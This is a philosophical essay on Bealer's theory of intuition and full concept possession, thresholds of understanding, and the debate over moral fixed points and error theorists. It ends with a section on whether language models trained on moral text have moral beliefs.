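This diagnosis predicts that Carnap's error will disappear on reflection without any new empirical information. But Bealer sets no time limit, and he warns that some lapses are deeply hidden and that recovery can be "long and hard". If Carnap still disagreed after fifty years, he might have a hidden lapse, a permanent misunderstanding or a different view. Bealer also thinks that almost everyone before Kripke and Putnam made the same mistake about whether water has to contain hydrogen. If so, a lapse can affect nearly everyone, and agreement is weaker evidence that no lapse has occurred. He accepts that philosophers should rule out such lapses before they treat a conclusion as final, but the only method he offers is more reflection of the same kind.

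Bealer does have a good reply to critics who distrust a whole class of intuitions. Christopher Hill proposed that a mental mechanism produces an intuition of possibility whenever two concepts can be combined without contradiction and the thinker has no evidence of a necessary connection between them. Because this mechanism makes it seem that there could be water without H₂O, Hill considers it highly unreliable for everyday kinds and their scientific composition. Bealer answers that Hill knows the mechanism is unreliable only because he accepts that water must be H₂O, and that the case for this necessity rests on intuitions about places like Twin Earth, which the same mechanism would produce. The reply shows that Hill can't reject all such intuitions, but it gives no way to decide which ones to keep.

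### Could philosophers do without science?

Bealer wants his theory to support what he calls the autonomy of philosophy. This is the claim that philosophers could in principle answer most of the central philosophical questions that standard methods can answer, and could do so without relying substantively on science. Strictly, the claim is only about possible thinkers. But *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* adds that we approximate such knowledge to the extent that we approximate the ideal, and Bealer personally believes that humanity can answer many of these questions by working together over long periods.

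Sarch (2010), in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, argues that the autonomy of philosophy would not follow even if Bealer were right about what full possession is. He also thinks Bealer's analysis of possession has serious problems. The argument for autonomy has at least two gaps. First, the analysis specifies what people could settle if they fully understood knowledge or freedom, but it does not establish that anyone could fully understand them, so Bealer still needs his separate premise that someone could. Second, in the 1998 and 1999 versions, completeness guarantees answers only to questions about what a property is, such as what knowledge is, and not to questions such as whether it is possible to know anything about the future. The 2004 version also covers other necessary truths, which narrows the second gap but makes full understanding harder to achieve.

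Bealer also distinguishes philosophy from science by saying that philosophy's central questions have necessary answers. Shaffer (2007), in *Bealer on the Autonomy of Philosophical and Scientific Knowledge*, objects that many philosophical truths are contingent, particularly those about ideal agents. His main example is the principle that if someone justifiably believes one claim, and justifiably believes that it implies a second, then she justifiably believes the second. Real people don't satisfy this principle, because their memory and computing power are limited. Shaffer therefore takes philosophers to be asking whether a person would satisfy it if those powers were unlimited. Even if she would, this is not a necessary truth, because an agent with unlimited powers might exist for only a picosecond, or live in a world ruled by a deceiving demon, and fail to draw the conclusion.

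Bealer could reply that these philosophers are asking what a person has justification to believe, not what an ideal agent would go on to believe. The answer to the first question might be necessary even if every agent fell short of the ideal. He also says only that *most* central questions are autonomous, so Shaffer would need many examples. Shaffer thinks there are plenty in ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, but Bealer's first reply may work for many of them.

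## Does possession come in degrees, and where is the threshold?

Bealer accepts that full understanding "might come in degrees, achieved to a greater or lesser extent", but his analysis defines only the complete kind. Probably nobody understands a concept such as promising completely, so a person deciding whether to trust her intuitions about promises needs to know how much understanding is enough for those intuitions to be mostly true, which Bealer's analysis doesn't specify.

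### Why the definition sets no lower limit

On Bealer's definition, one exception is enough to disqualify a mode of understanding, and more exceptions make no difference. A woman might understand what a polygon is except that she can never settle whether a figure that crosses itself, like a five-pointed star drawn in one line, is one. A man might know only that polygons are shapes. Neither understands the concept completely, and the definition does not rank one's understanding above the other's.

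To rank thinkers by the share of test identities they could settle correctly, we would have to choose which identities to count and how much weight to give each. This is because there are infinitely many test identities, and a share of an infinite collection depends on the order in which we go through it. For example, the share of even numbers among the whole numbers approaches a half in their usual order, but a third if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one.

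Bealer's definition does set one limit, on how confused a person can be about neighbouring concepts and still fully understand a given one. He says that we know of no principled way to draw this line, "and perhaps we never will". A person checking her own intuitions needs to know where the line is, though the definition requires only that it exist. Bealer's claim that we approximate ideal conditions for elementary questions doesn't help her, because it concerns how well we think, and she may be thinking very well with a concept she has misunderstood.

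### Could understanding be all or nothing?

Perhaps there is no threshold to find, because no one can partially understand a concept. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, quotes the philosopher Kent Bach, who sees how someone can use a *word* she incompletely understands, but not what understanding a *concept* could involve beyond possessing it. On this view, Burge's patient has an imperfect grasp of the word "arthritis" but simply has the concept.

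Philosophers have traditionally held that understanding a concept involves knowing its analysis. Rattan's example is the analysis of validity, on which an argument is valid exactly when its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. But a student who wonders whether this analysis is right is already thinking about validity, so she must have had the concept before she began to doubt the analysis. This is a good reason to deny that having the concept requires knowing the analysis, but it doesn't show that she fully understands the concept. Bealer would agree that she already has it.

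Rattan also describes a harder challenge, which starts from the idea that thought is transparent, meaning that if *p* and *q* are the same thought, anyone who can think them ought not to take conflicting attitudes to them. Suppose the analysis merely expresses the concept of validity in other words. Then the analysis expresses the same thought as "an argument is valid exactly when it is valid", and the student both believes and doubts that thought. Either her doubt is unreasonable or thought is not transparent.

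Rattan rejects both challenges and regards incomplete understanding as part of how philosophers work. Bealer can avoid the second challenge more directly. His test questions concern whether two properties are the same, and he holds that different concepts can pick out the same property, so the student could believe one thought and doubt another.

Bach's view is also unusual, since, as Greenberg says, Burge has convinced most philosophers that a person can think with a concept she does not fully grasp. And denying this would not remove the need for a threshold. If the patient understands the concept of arthritis as well as his doctor does, something else, such as the doctor's grasp of the word, must explain why the doctor's intuitions about the concept are better. We could then ask how good a person's grasp of the word has to be.

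### If nobody fully understands "set"

Someone could instead accept that understanding can be partial but insist that only complete understanding makes intuitions reliable. Bealer's example for his remark about degrees, the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, counts against this. On his view, if no possible thinker could settle the hypothesis, then nobody completely understands the concept of a set.

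Even if set theorists don't fully understand the concept of a set, they are still right about a great deal. They know that sets with the same members are identical, and that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. If only complete understanding made intuitions reliable, we could not explain why they are right about so much.

Bealer suggests that our understanding may move around a "cloud" of related concepts. Although he does not use the suggestion this way, it could explain why someone's intuitions are reliable on some questions about a concept but not on others. Suppose there are several precise concepts of a set, and the continuum hypothesis is true on some of them and false on others. If a mathematician's understanding moves among these concepts, that can lead her intuitions astray only on questions whose answers depend on which concept she has in mind.

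This suggests that a thinker with partial understanding should trust their intuitions wherever all the candidate concepts agree. But they may not know where the concepts disagree. For example, Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis in 1878, but it took until 1963 for Paul Cohen to complete the proof that the standard axioms don't settle it.

### A gap or a vague boundary?

Another possibility is that mathematicians understand the concept of a set perfectly and the concept itself is indefinite on this point. To assess this, we have to distinguish partial understanding of a precise concept from full understanding of a vague one.

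Some people are unsure whether zero is even. It is, because an even number is twice a whole number and zero is twice zero. The concept is precise, but these people understand it incompletely. A woman looking at a blue-green shade may be just as unsure whether it is blue, though she understands "blue" as well as anyone. She is unsure because the shade is a borderline case.

In a note on borderline cases, Bealer allows that some propositions about them may be neither true nor false. He says that the intuitions of someone with full understanding, once she has organized them, should follow the "contour of vagueness". Some shades should seem to her clearly blue and others clearly not, and it should seem to her that there is no definite answer about whether a blue-green shade is blue. Bealer requires this only where there is a definite fact "at some order". For example, it may be indefinite whether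 a shade is blue but definite that it is a borderline case. He adds that even justice and knowledge may be vague.

The two kinds of uncertainty may look the same at first. With better thinking, the people who were unsure about zero would eventually settle on "even", and the woman would settle on "no definite answer", which Bealer's procedure allows as a final verdict.

Hesitation and mistakes in applying a concept are poor evidence that the concept is vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people classify robins as birds faster than they do penguins or ostriches, which they are also more likely to leave out by mistake. Psychologists have found similar effects for the concept of an odd number, which has no borderline cases.

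If ideal thinkers would permanently conclude that the continuum hypothesis has no definite truth value, then the concept of a set is indefinite on this point, and mathematicians may already understand the concept completely. If they would keep changing their answer, as the cloud picture suggests, then nobody understands it completely. Cohen's result does not settle which possibility is correct, because it concerns only what follows from the standard axioms, and a better thinker might discover new axioms.

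### Two speakers and a hundred questions

If partial understanding can support reliable intuitions, the obvious proposal is that understanding comes in degrees and intuitions become reliable above some threshold. Audi and Huemer seem to assume something like this when they require "adequate" understanding or an "adequate" grasp, though neither gives a figure. An invented example shows why a figure would be hard to choose.

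Ruth and Daniel each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about promising, all of which have definite answers. One asks whether a person can promise by nodding. Ruth gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and leaves 20 blank because neither answer seems true to her. Daniel gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Let coverage be the share of questions a speaker answers, and accuracy the share of those answers that are right:

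- Ruth's coverage is 80/100, or 80%, and her accuracy is 70/80, or 87.5%.
- Daniel's coverage is 100/100, or 100%, and his accuracy is 80/100, or 80%.

Ruth is more accurate, but Daniel covers more. These measures correspond roughly to Bealer's conditions of correctness and completeness, which he says concern the quality and quantity of a thinker's intuitions. A cut-off of 85% accuracy would admit only Ruth, and one of 75 right answers only Daniel.

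Perhaps neither of them understands promising better than the other. If we compare levels of understanding one respect at a time, as Bealer compares cognitive conditions, understanding comes in degrees, but we cannot place everyone on a single scale.

Daniel's extra right answers may not show more understanding either. If Ruth tossed a coin for each of her 20 blanks, she would on average get ten right and ten wrong, bringing her to Daniel's result of 80 right and 20 wrong. Daniel may just be more willing to guess. A guess is not an intuition in Bealer's sense, so a fair test would count only the answers that seem true to the speaker.

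The result also depends on which questions the quiz writer chooses. Suppose half were about ordinary promises, such as a spoken promise to return a ladder, and half were about unusual ones, such as nods. Ruth got all 50 ordinary questions right. On the 50 unusual ones, she got 20 right and 10 wrong and left 20 blank. Daniel got 80% of each kind right. The table shows how they would score at the same rates on quizzes with a different mix.

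| Ordinary and unusual questions | Ruth: right, wrong, blank | Ruth: coverage | Ruth: accuracy | Daniel: coverage | Daniel: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 70, 10, 20 | 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 80% |
| 90 and 10 | 94, 2, 4 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 and 90 | 46, 18, 36 | 64% | 72% | 100% | 80% |

On the quiz with mostly ordinary questions, Ruth gets more right answers than Daniel and is more accurate. On the quiz with mostly unusual questions, Daniel does better on both measures, even though Ruth's understanding has not changed.

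A quiz can miss a gap in a student's understanding of a concept if it covers the wrong features. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parallelograms and rhombuses, which are both closed plane figures with four sides and parallel opposite sides. A student who knew only this about rhombuses would get full marks on a quiz about those features without knowing that a rhombus has four equal sides, which distinguishes it from other parallelograms.

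### Reliable about some things

Since one overall score leaves out so much, it may be better to say which parts of a concept a person understands. Bealer does this in the 1998 version of his polygon example, where he supposes that someone possesses the concept determinately in all respects except perhaps those concerning triangles and rectangles. On this approach, we could trust her intuitions about octagons before asking her anything about triangles.

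His reply to critics treats Mary's limited understanding in the same way, as determinate in all respects except the ability to recognize certain experiences.

This approach is a better guide than an overall score, as long as the respects are not too narrow. If every question had its own respect, saying that Ruth understands promising in respect of question 12 would mean only that she gets question 12 right, and we could infer nothing about question 13. A useful respect has to group questions that the same gap or mistake would affect. Suppose all ten of Ruth's mistakes come from the idea that nobody can promise without using words. Then we shouldn't trust her about nods and handshakes, but we can still trust her about spoken promises.

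Bealer's analysis separates knowing what sort of thing an elm is, as Putnam did, from knowing more particular facts about elms. To understand the concept fully, Bealer says, someone in Putnam's position would need roughly enough information to "begin doing the science" of the trees on his own. This is the closest Bealer comes to giving a minimum. The number of truths a person has learned does not measure how well he understands the concept. Bealer considers the worry that someone could learn truths in an order that never improved his understanding. For instance, he might learn who planted every elm in the county and still be unable to recognize one.

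Even if we say that someone understands a concept in some respects and not others, we still have to set a threshold for understanding within each respect. We would probably say that Ruth understood ordinary promises if she were right about 49 of the 50, but probably not if she were right about 30.

### Enough for what?

In everyday speech, how much someone must know to count as understanding something seems to vary with our purposes. A teacher choosing a six-year-old's next exercise may say the child understands addition. A lecturer may say an undergraduate who adds perfectly doesn't really understand addition, because he can't prove anything about it. Bealer wrote in 1998 that full possession is what we mean when we speak of understanding a concept, but a year later he wrote that it is what we "usually" mean, which allows for the teacher's remark.

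A purpose can also settle the choice between Ruth and Daniel. Suppose we give one point for each right answer and take away *k* points for each wrong one, where *k* is larger when mistakes do more harm. Ruth scores 70 − 10*k* and Daniel scores 80 − 20*k*, so they tie at 60 when *k* is 1. If they are helping a friend think of objections to a plan, *k* might be only 0.5, and Daniel wins 70 to 65. If they are advising someone who could lose his house, *k* might be 3, and Ruth wins 40 to 20.

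No philosopher discussed so far defends a threshold for concept possession that shifts with our purposes. We should be cautious about one, because our purposes determine how much reliability we should ask for without making anyone more reliable. Ruth's intuition about a nod is no more likely to be true when little depends on it. If we let the threshold shift, we should say that she understands promising well enough for a particular task, and we still have to find out how reliable she is at that task.

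### What a threshold would have to specify

A defensible threshold would have to be much more specific than "adequate understanding". For promising, it might require that when a speaker reflects for a week on yes-or-no questions about spoken promises between adults, at least nine in ten of the answers that then seem true to her are true. Ruth might meet this standard but fail a similar one for promises made without words.

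The week of reflection lets the speaker correct careless slips. She would have to work alone that week, since otherwise she might just repeat what someone had told her. The threshold should also limit how many questions she may leave blank, because a speaker who answers only one question and gets it right has perfect accuracy. The figure of nine in ten could vary with the purpose. Whoever marks the answers must be able to tell which are right without relying on the speaker's intuitions. A lawyer can look up whether a contract has to be in writing, but there is no such authority on promises.

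Even a threshold this precise would not explain why anyone's intuitions are reliable, because it defines sufficient understanding by the reliable intuitions it produces. An explanation would have to describe sufficient understanding in some other way.

Bealer's account of temporary lapses suggests a threshold. The student who thought that −3 was prime noticed a conflict among his own intuitions and resolved it, whereas Burge's patient needed his doctor to correct him. Perhaps a person understands a concept well enough when the rest of her intuitions would lead her to find and correct her mistakes without help. Ruth might imagine a bridegroom who cannot speak and nods when the registrar asks for his vow. If it seems to her that he has made a promise, she has a reason to give up the idea that promises need words.

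This proposal describes a capacity instead of a score, but we still need to know how reliable a thinker must already be. Bealer says that we can correct our lapses because our larger body of intuitions is "sufficiently reliable", but he doesn't say how reliable that is. A simple calculation suggests a minimum. Suppose that three of Ruth's intuitions bear on the same yes-or-no question, and she sides with the majority. Suppose also that each is equally likely to be right, independently of the others. If each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority has an 89.6% chance, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority has only a 35.2% chance. Comparing intuitions therefore helps her if each is right more than half the time, and makes things worse if each is right less often than that.

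But intuitions about one concept are rarely independent. Ruth's idea about words could make her wrong about nods, handshakes and raised hands, and then the majority would be wrong too. She could be right about nine promises in ten and still never discover this mistake, if nothing else she found obvious conflicted with it. Whether she can correct it depends less on how often she is right than on whether she has a true intuition, like the one about the bridegroom, that conflicts with the false ones. Bealer thinks lapses are especially common in ethics, so this matters a good deal for a concept like promising.

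## Do people who reject basic moral claims possess moral concepts?

Ruth is wrong about nods and handshakes, but presumably she agrees that breaking a promise is usually wrong. A moral error theorist thinks that nothing is morally wrong. On her view, people who call an act wrong are ascribing a property that nothing has. She may hate cruelty and keep all her promises, but if a senior colleague humiliates a junior one in public for fun, she will deny that he has done anything wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who says this fully understands wrongness, or even has the concept.

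### Is "good" semantically stable?

Bealer's theory bears on this dispute only if moral concepts are semantically stable, that is, only if any community in an epistemic situation qualitatively identical to ours would mean the same thing by its moral words as we do. In 1996, Bealer hypothesized that "good", "fair" and "ought" are stable.

He supports the hypothesis one term at a time, partly with Twin Earth cases. For "conscious", he imagines a planet whose inhabitants behave exactly as we do but have different microscopic fibres in their heads. It would not be odd to call these people conscious, though it would be odd to call the liquid on Twin Earth water. "Wrong" seems to pass the same test. If these people humiliate each other for fun, learning what their nerves are made of gives us no reason to deny that the humiliation is wrong.

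Suppose another community applies "wrong" to quite different acts and has quite different intuitions about them. Its epistemic situation is not identical to ours, so it is no counterexample to stability in this sense. But we can't tell from stability alone whether its members misunderstand wrongness, understand it and make mistakes, or have a different concept.

Stability also doesn't imply that any actual person fully understands goodness. In 1999, Bealer claimed only that "some cognitive agent or other" could possess such concepts determinately. In a note to the 1996 paper, he had said it was not obvious whether there are genuine evaluative concepts at all, or whether anyone possesses them determinately. He compared "big", which people may disagree about because there is no genuine concept of being big. He thought his theory could survive a negative answer to either question. The 1999 claim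 could be true even if no human being fully understands goodness, but not if there is no concept of goodness.

### The moral fixed points

The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau are much more confident about ordinary people. In 2014 they argued that anyone competent with moral concepts can know certain substantive moral truths, which they call the moral fixed points. Two examples are that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. "Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong, or wrong as far as it goes, though something more important might outweigh it. The fixed points apply only to beings like us in a world like ours.

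Cuneo and Shafer-Landau defend non-naturalism, the view that there are moral truths that natural facts alone do not make true. They hold that the fixed points are conceptual truths, which are true because of the essences of their constituent concepts. If the concept of wrongness essentially applies to every case of humiliating someone simply for pleasure, then the fixed point about humiliation is true without needing a separate moral fact to make it true.

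Kyriacou, in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, sets out the four marks by which Cuneo and Shafer-Landau recognize a conceptual truth:

- It is necessary. If humiliating people for pleasure is wrong, it could not have been otherwise for beings like us.
- It has "framework status", which means that it helps to fix what counts as the subject. A code that allowed such humiliation, and rejected most of the other fixed points too, would not be a moral code but a code of some other kind.
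- Denying it bewilders competent people.
- People can know it a priori, by understanding the concepts in it.

The marks are evidence, but not proof, that a proposition is a conceptual truth. A proposition can have them without being obvious. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think it is a conceptual truth that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, though philosophers took a long time to notice it.

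Bealer's 1999 analysis tests thinkers on property-identities. It doesn't directly test anyone on the fixed point about humiliation, because humiliating people is only one way of acting wrongly and not what wrongness is. But a thinker who had settled what wrongness is could presumably work out whether humiliating people is wrong. The 2004 version covers all necessary truths, so it would test her on the fixed point directly.

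If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who denies one is "conceptually deficient". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe four forms of this. The first is lacking the concept altogether. Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, mentions the theory that psychopaths process words like "kill" in the same neutral way as "table" or "tree", which might mean they don't really have some moral concepts. In the other three, people have the concept but miss what it involves. Someone with an inadequate grasp of wrongness doesn't see that it applies to some of the clearest cases. A soldier who thinks nothing done to a conquered people could be wrong has a confused grasp. Someone with a good grasp may still not accept what follows from it, perhaps because a clever argument has misled her.

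Bealer would treat these people differently. If the theory is right, the psychopath doesn't possess the concept even nominally. The soldier and the person with an inadequate grasp possess it nominally but don't fully understand it. The person misled by an argument may understand it fully. The word "deficient" applies to all of them, and much of the dispute about error theorists depends on which one a writer has in mind.

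### Ingram's argument

Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, is sympathetic to non-naturalism but uses the error theorist to argue against this version of it. His argument has four steps:

1. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who rejects them is conceptually deficient.
2. Error theorists reject all of them.
3. We have reason to deny that error theorists are conceptually deficient.
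4. So we have reason to deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths.

The third step needs the most support. Ingram points out that error theorists and non-naturalists agree about what moral words mean. Both think calling an act wrong commits the speaker to a property that is not part of nature. They disagree about whether such properties exist, which is a metaphysical question. So error theorists neither lack the concept nor misunderstand it, and the only remaining charge is that they fail to see what it implies. Ingram thinks this charge is ad hoc without independent grounds.

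Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do offer some grounds. They say that error theorists reason badly, because they give up highly evident moral claims for controversial philosophical ones. Ingram replies that philosophers do this all the time. It is very plausible that time is real and that people have free will, yet some philosophers deny these claims because of disputed arguments, and nobody thinks their method illegitimate. In the usual method, as he describes it, a philosopher puts her intuitions in order, looks for a theory that would vindicate them, and revises the theory if it fails. If every revision fails, she concludes that the intuitions were mistaken and explains why. An error theorist may have gone through all these stages, trying non-naturalism first and then a theory on which wrongness is a natural property.

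This is a good defence of the error theorist's method, but someone using a good method can still miss a conceptual truth. Before Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, careful philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right about knowledge, those philosophers failed to see something their concept implied. They were then "deficient" in the broad sense, though nobody would say they didn't understand the word "know".

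Ingram's argument therefore faces a dilemma. If "deficient" includes everyone who misses an implication, the first step is true by definition, but we can't know whether error theorists are deficient until we know whether the fixed points are conceptual truths. If "deficient" means having a poor understanding, the third step is very plausible, but the first is doubtful, because people with a good understanding can miss an implication. Ingram can still say that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have not shown that error theorists miss anything, but this only leaves the fixed points unproved and doesn't show that there are none.

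### "If anything is wrong"

A different objection avoids this dilemma by explaining why the fixed points seem to be conceptual truths when they are not. In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) compare them with the claim that God rewards benevolence. A Christian may think that a faith without this claim would not be Christianity, so the claim has framework status for her. But it can't be a conceptual truth, because it implies that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence.

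Evers and Streumer revise the fixed points in the same way, so that the conceptual truth is only that if anything is wrong, humiliating others simply for pleasure is wrong. An error theorist can accept this and still deny that anything is wrong, much as Williamson's Peter knows what a vixen would be but thinks that there are none. She can also explain the four marks. The unconditional claim would be necessary if it were true, and a priori if anyone could know it. The conditional claim can fix what counts as a moral code. People may find error theory bewildering because it is emotionally hard to accept. Streumer himself defends an error theory about all normative judgements and argues that nobody, including him, can believe it.

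One might object that ordinary conceptual truths would then need the same revision, even though we can say that unmarried men are bachelors without adding "if anything is a bachelor". Evers and Streumer answer that the concepts of a bachelor and of an unmarried man are the same, so a man who satisfies one needs nothing more to satisfy the other. An act of humiliation, however, is wrong only if the world also contains wrongness.

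Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could deny this by saying that once a case of humiliation exists, the nature of the concept is enough to make it wrong. Evers and Streumer think this reply would force them to give up their realism. They imagine an anti-moralist who has a rival concept, "wrong-anti", instead of ours. He avoids acts he judges wrong-anti and blames people who commit them, just as we do with wrong acts. But he takes it to be a conceptual truth that stopping people from slaughtering others for recreation is wrong-anti. If our concept is enough to make such slaughter wrong, his seems to be enough to make stopping it wrong-anti. We can tell him that he *should* use our concept, but he can answer that we should-anti use his. Most non-naturalists would say that the world contains wrongness but no wrongness-anti, but someone who thinks that concepts are enough can't say this.

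Bealer makes a similar point in a 1996 note. Critics of intuition often say that people's moral intuitions conflict. He replies that nearly all the supposed conflicts concern "categorical" claims, which assert outright that something is good or ought to be so, and he doubts that we have genuine a priori intuitions about these. The one moral intuition he calls vivid is the much more modest one that, possibly, not everything both ought to be so and ought not to be so. An error theorist could agree with that, and with the conditional about humiliation. If our real intuitions are all of this modest kind, she may share every one of them.

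### Does theory blind the error theorist?

Kyriacou defends the fixed points against Ingram by asking what sort of deficiency error theorists might have. He suggests that good character helps people master moral concepts, whereas someone callous or sadistic may fail to see that torturing children for fun is wrong. He thinks that error theorists, unlike such people, grasp the fixed points intuitively but refuse to accept them on reflection because of their theories. He calls this a "meta-conceptual" deficiency and compares it to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "theory-induced blindness". Error theorists may even know that humiliation is wrong without knowing that they know it.

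He suggests that an intellectual vice may be stopping them. They may insist narrow-mindedly on a strict naturalism, on which having fewer kinds of things in the world matters more than saving what seems evident.

Kyriacou's description fits Bealer's distinction between intuition and belief. If humiliation still seems wrong to the error theorist, she resembles the logician to whom the naive truth schema still seems true. But Kyriacou also says that the error theorist's mastery of moral concepts is good enough to grasp conceptual truths reliably, so he grants the third step of Ingram's argument, at least in the narrow sense of "deficient". He can then keep the fixed points only by rejecting the first step in that same sense and accepting that a person could deny a conceptual truth while understanding it well.

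In his answer, *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, Ingram (2018) makes two objections. First, a vice can explain an error only if there is an error, and if error theory is true, giving up the intuition about humiliation is right. Kyriacou must therefore first establish what the two sides disagree about, namely that the fixed points are conceptual truths and that their four marks don't have the explanation Evers and Streumer give.

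Second, the vice doesn't fit every error theorist. If error theorists were narrow-minded about naturalism, they should defend it wherever it was at stake, for example in debates about numbers or consciousness. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, did hope for an empirical account of numbers and identity. But someone could think that conscious experience lies outside nature and still find objective wrongness too strange to believe in. To include such a person, Kyriacou would have to narrow the charge, first to narrow-mindedness about the foundations of ethics and then to narrow-mindedness about error theory itself. The charge would then predict only that error theorists will defend error theory. Error theorists could also say that their opponents are blinded by their own theories.

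The second objection refutes the claim that one vice explains every case, but defending the fixed points doesn't require a single explanation. Students who get the same sum wrong may have made different mistakes, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau expect the explanation to vary from person to person. The first objection is harder to answer, since we can't use someone's rejection of a claim as evidence of a fault until we have some other reason to think the claim is true.

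### Competence and coincidence

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also want the fixed points to explain how moral knowledge is possible. Non-natural moral facts may have no effects on anyone, so Benacerraf's question about how we can know about numbers applies to them too. Some critics add that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true. These critics argue that, with so many possible moral systems, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the correct one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that every possible moral system for beings like us includes the fixed points, so anyone who thinks competently about morality will get at least those right, and not by luck.

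Werner (2020), in *Why conceptual competence won't help the non-naturalist epistemologist*, rejects this kind of reply. He accepts that non-naturalists have to explain why it is no accident that justified moral beliefs are connected with the moral truth. Some do so by saying that competence with moral terms guarantees that certain beliefs are true. Werner argues that this explanation leaves them unable to account for the strongly normative content of moral beliefs. When non-naturalists say that humiliation is wrong, they mean that people really ought to avoid it, not just that the word "wrong" applies to it under rules we happen to follow.

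The anti-moralist helps show why this is a problem. Suppose that competence with "wrong" guarantees true beliefs about humiliation because being competent partly consists in applying the word to such acts. Competence with the anti-moralist's "wrong-anti" then guarantees true beliefs too, and each community is right by its own concept. It is no longer a coincidence that our beliefs are true, but it may still be one that we grew up with the concept that people really ought to follow.

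A non-naturalist could make authority part of the meaning of "wrong", so that the word applies only to what everyone really ought to avoid. That would exclude the anti-moralist's concept. But then competence with the word no longer guarantees that humiliation is wrong, because a competent speaker may wonder whether everyone really ought to avoid it. A non-naturalist who relies on competence seems able to guarantee true beliefs or secure morality's authority, but not both.

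Full understanding in Bealer's sense might help more here than competence does. If this authority is part of the meaning of "wrong", a thinker who fully understood it could in principle settle whether humiliation is wrong, provided the claim is necessarily true or necessarily false. But this only helps people who understand wrongness fully or almost fully, and Bealer claims only that some possible thinker could do so.

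### Three diagnoses

Suppose that humiliating people for pleasure really is wrong, and necessarily so. An error theorist who denies this has at least nominal possession of the concept of wrongness, since she has beliefs about it, such as the belief that nothing is wrong. She might have only nominal possession. If so, she could never permanently settle the truth about humiliation, however well she thought, without changing how she understands wrongness. That is hard to believe of someone who can say as well as anyone else which acts would be wrong if any were. Many error theorists presumably also began with ordinary moral beliefs and gave them up because of an argument. It would be strange if they had lost their understanding of wrongness by accepting an argument about it.

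The second diagnosis is that she fully understands wrongness but is thinking under poor conditions. This fits Bealer's view best, and Kyriacou's account is close to it. Its defenders must hold that she would give up her theory if she thought under better conditions. If she rejects wrongness because it isn't needed in science, Bealer can point out that theoretical processing starts from intuitions and excludes empirical beliefs. But her reason may itself be an intuition, for instance that no fact could give people a reason to act regardless of what they want. Then two of her intuitions conflict, and Bealer has to predict that she would eventually keep the one about humiliation.

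On the third diagnosis, she fully understands wrongness and thinks as well as any being could, but her deviant intuitions still lead her to conclude permanently that nothing is wrong. Williamson can accept this, since on his view understanding a claim never guarantees assent to it. Bealer can't, because such a thinker would show that full understanding lacks correctness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can't either, because they think that full competence includes a disposition to affirm the fixed points. Ingram doesn't have to choose between the second and third diagnoses, because he only needs to say that her mistake is about what the world contains and not about the concept. Audi can also leave the matter open, since on his view understanding has to justify belief but doesn't have to produce it.

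If the error theorist is right, she has to explain everyone else's intuitions about humiliation. She can say that these intuitions are false, and if Bealer's theory is correct, that people who have them either misunderstand wrongness or have not thought about it well enough. Or she can agree with Evers and Streumer that what really seems true to people is the conditional claim, to which they add the belief that some things are wrong. In that case nobody's intuitions, including hers, are deviant.

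The most useful question to ask her is whether humiliation still seems wrong to her when she sets her theory aside. If it does, the first diagnosis loses most of its appeal, because she has the intuition that someone with full understanding should have. If it no longer seems wrong, her answer fits all three diagnoses, and critics can again object that Bealer's theory can be used to attribute any dissent to faulty understanding or thinking without independent evidence of either.

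## Where a language model trained on moral text would fall

The error theorist can set her theory aside and ask herself whether humiliating people for fun still seems wrong. A large language model will answer that it is wrong and give good reasons, but it is much less clear that anything seems wrong to the model. Such a model might use moral words as competently as most people without fully understanding moral concepts, or even without having them.

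Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in the training text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The training text, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* as essentially the whole internet, includes sermons, advice columns, court judgments and arguments between strangers, many of them mistaken. Developers usually then train the model further on human ratings of its answers. The model answers a question by picking one word after another according to the probabilities it has learned.

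### Does a model have moral beliefs?

Even nominal possession of a moral concept in Bealer's sense requires attitudes such as belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have such attitudes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that some people credit models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities while others see shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

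Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that language models really have beliefs. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it, and then argue that mental states come in networks. Something that answers questions will normally know things, anything that knows things has beliefs, and anything that acts has intentions and goals. Suppose a user asks whether she may break her promise to help a friend move house because she would rather go to the cinema, and the model answers that she shouldn't. On this view, the model has understood and answered a question about promising, which is strong evidence that it has a belief about promising.

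A sceptic can imagine a machine that gives the same answers without thinking anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that they are offering evidence that models have beliefs, not a theory of what beliefs are, and that evidence can be good even if such a machine is possible. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we may conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. They also reject the complaint that a model is "just" autocomplete, because a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil and also an artistic treasure. They think the sceptic has to identify a feature that people have and models lack, and show that nothing without it has a mind.

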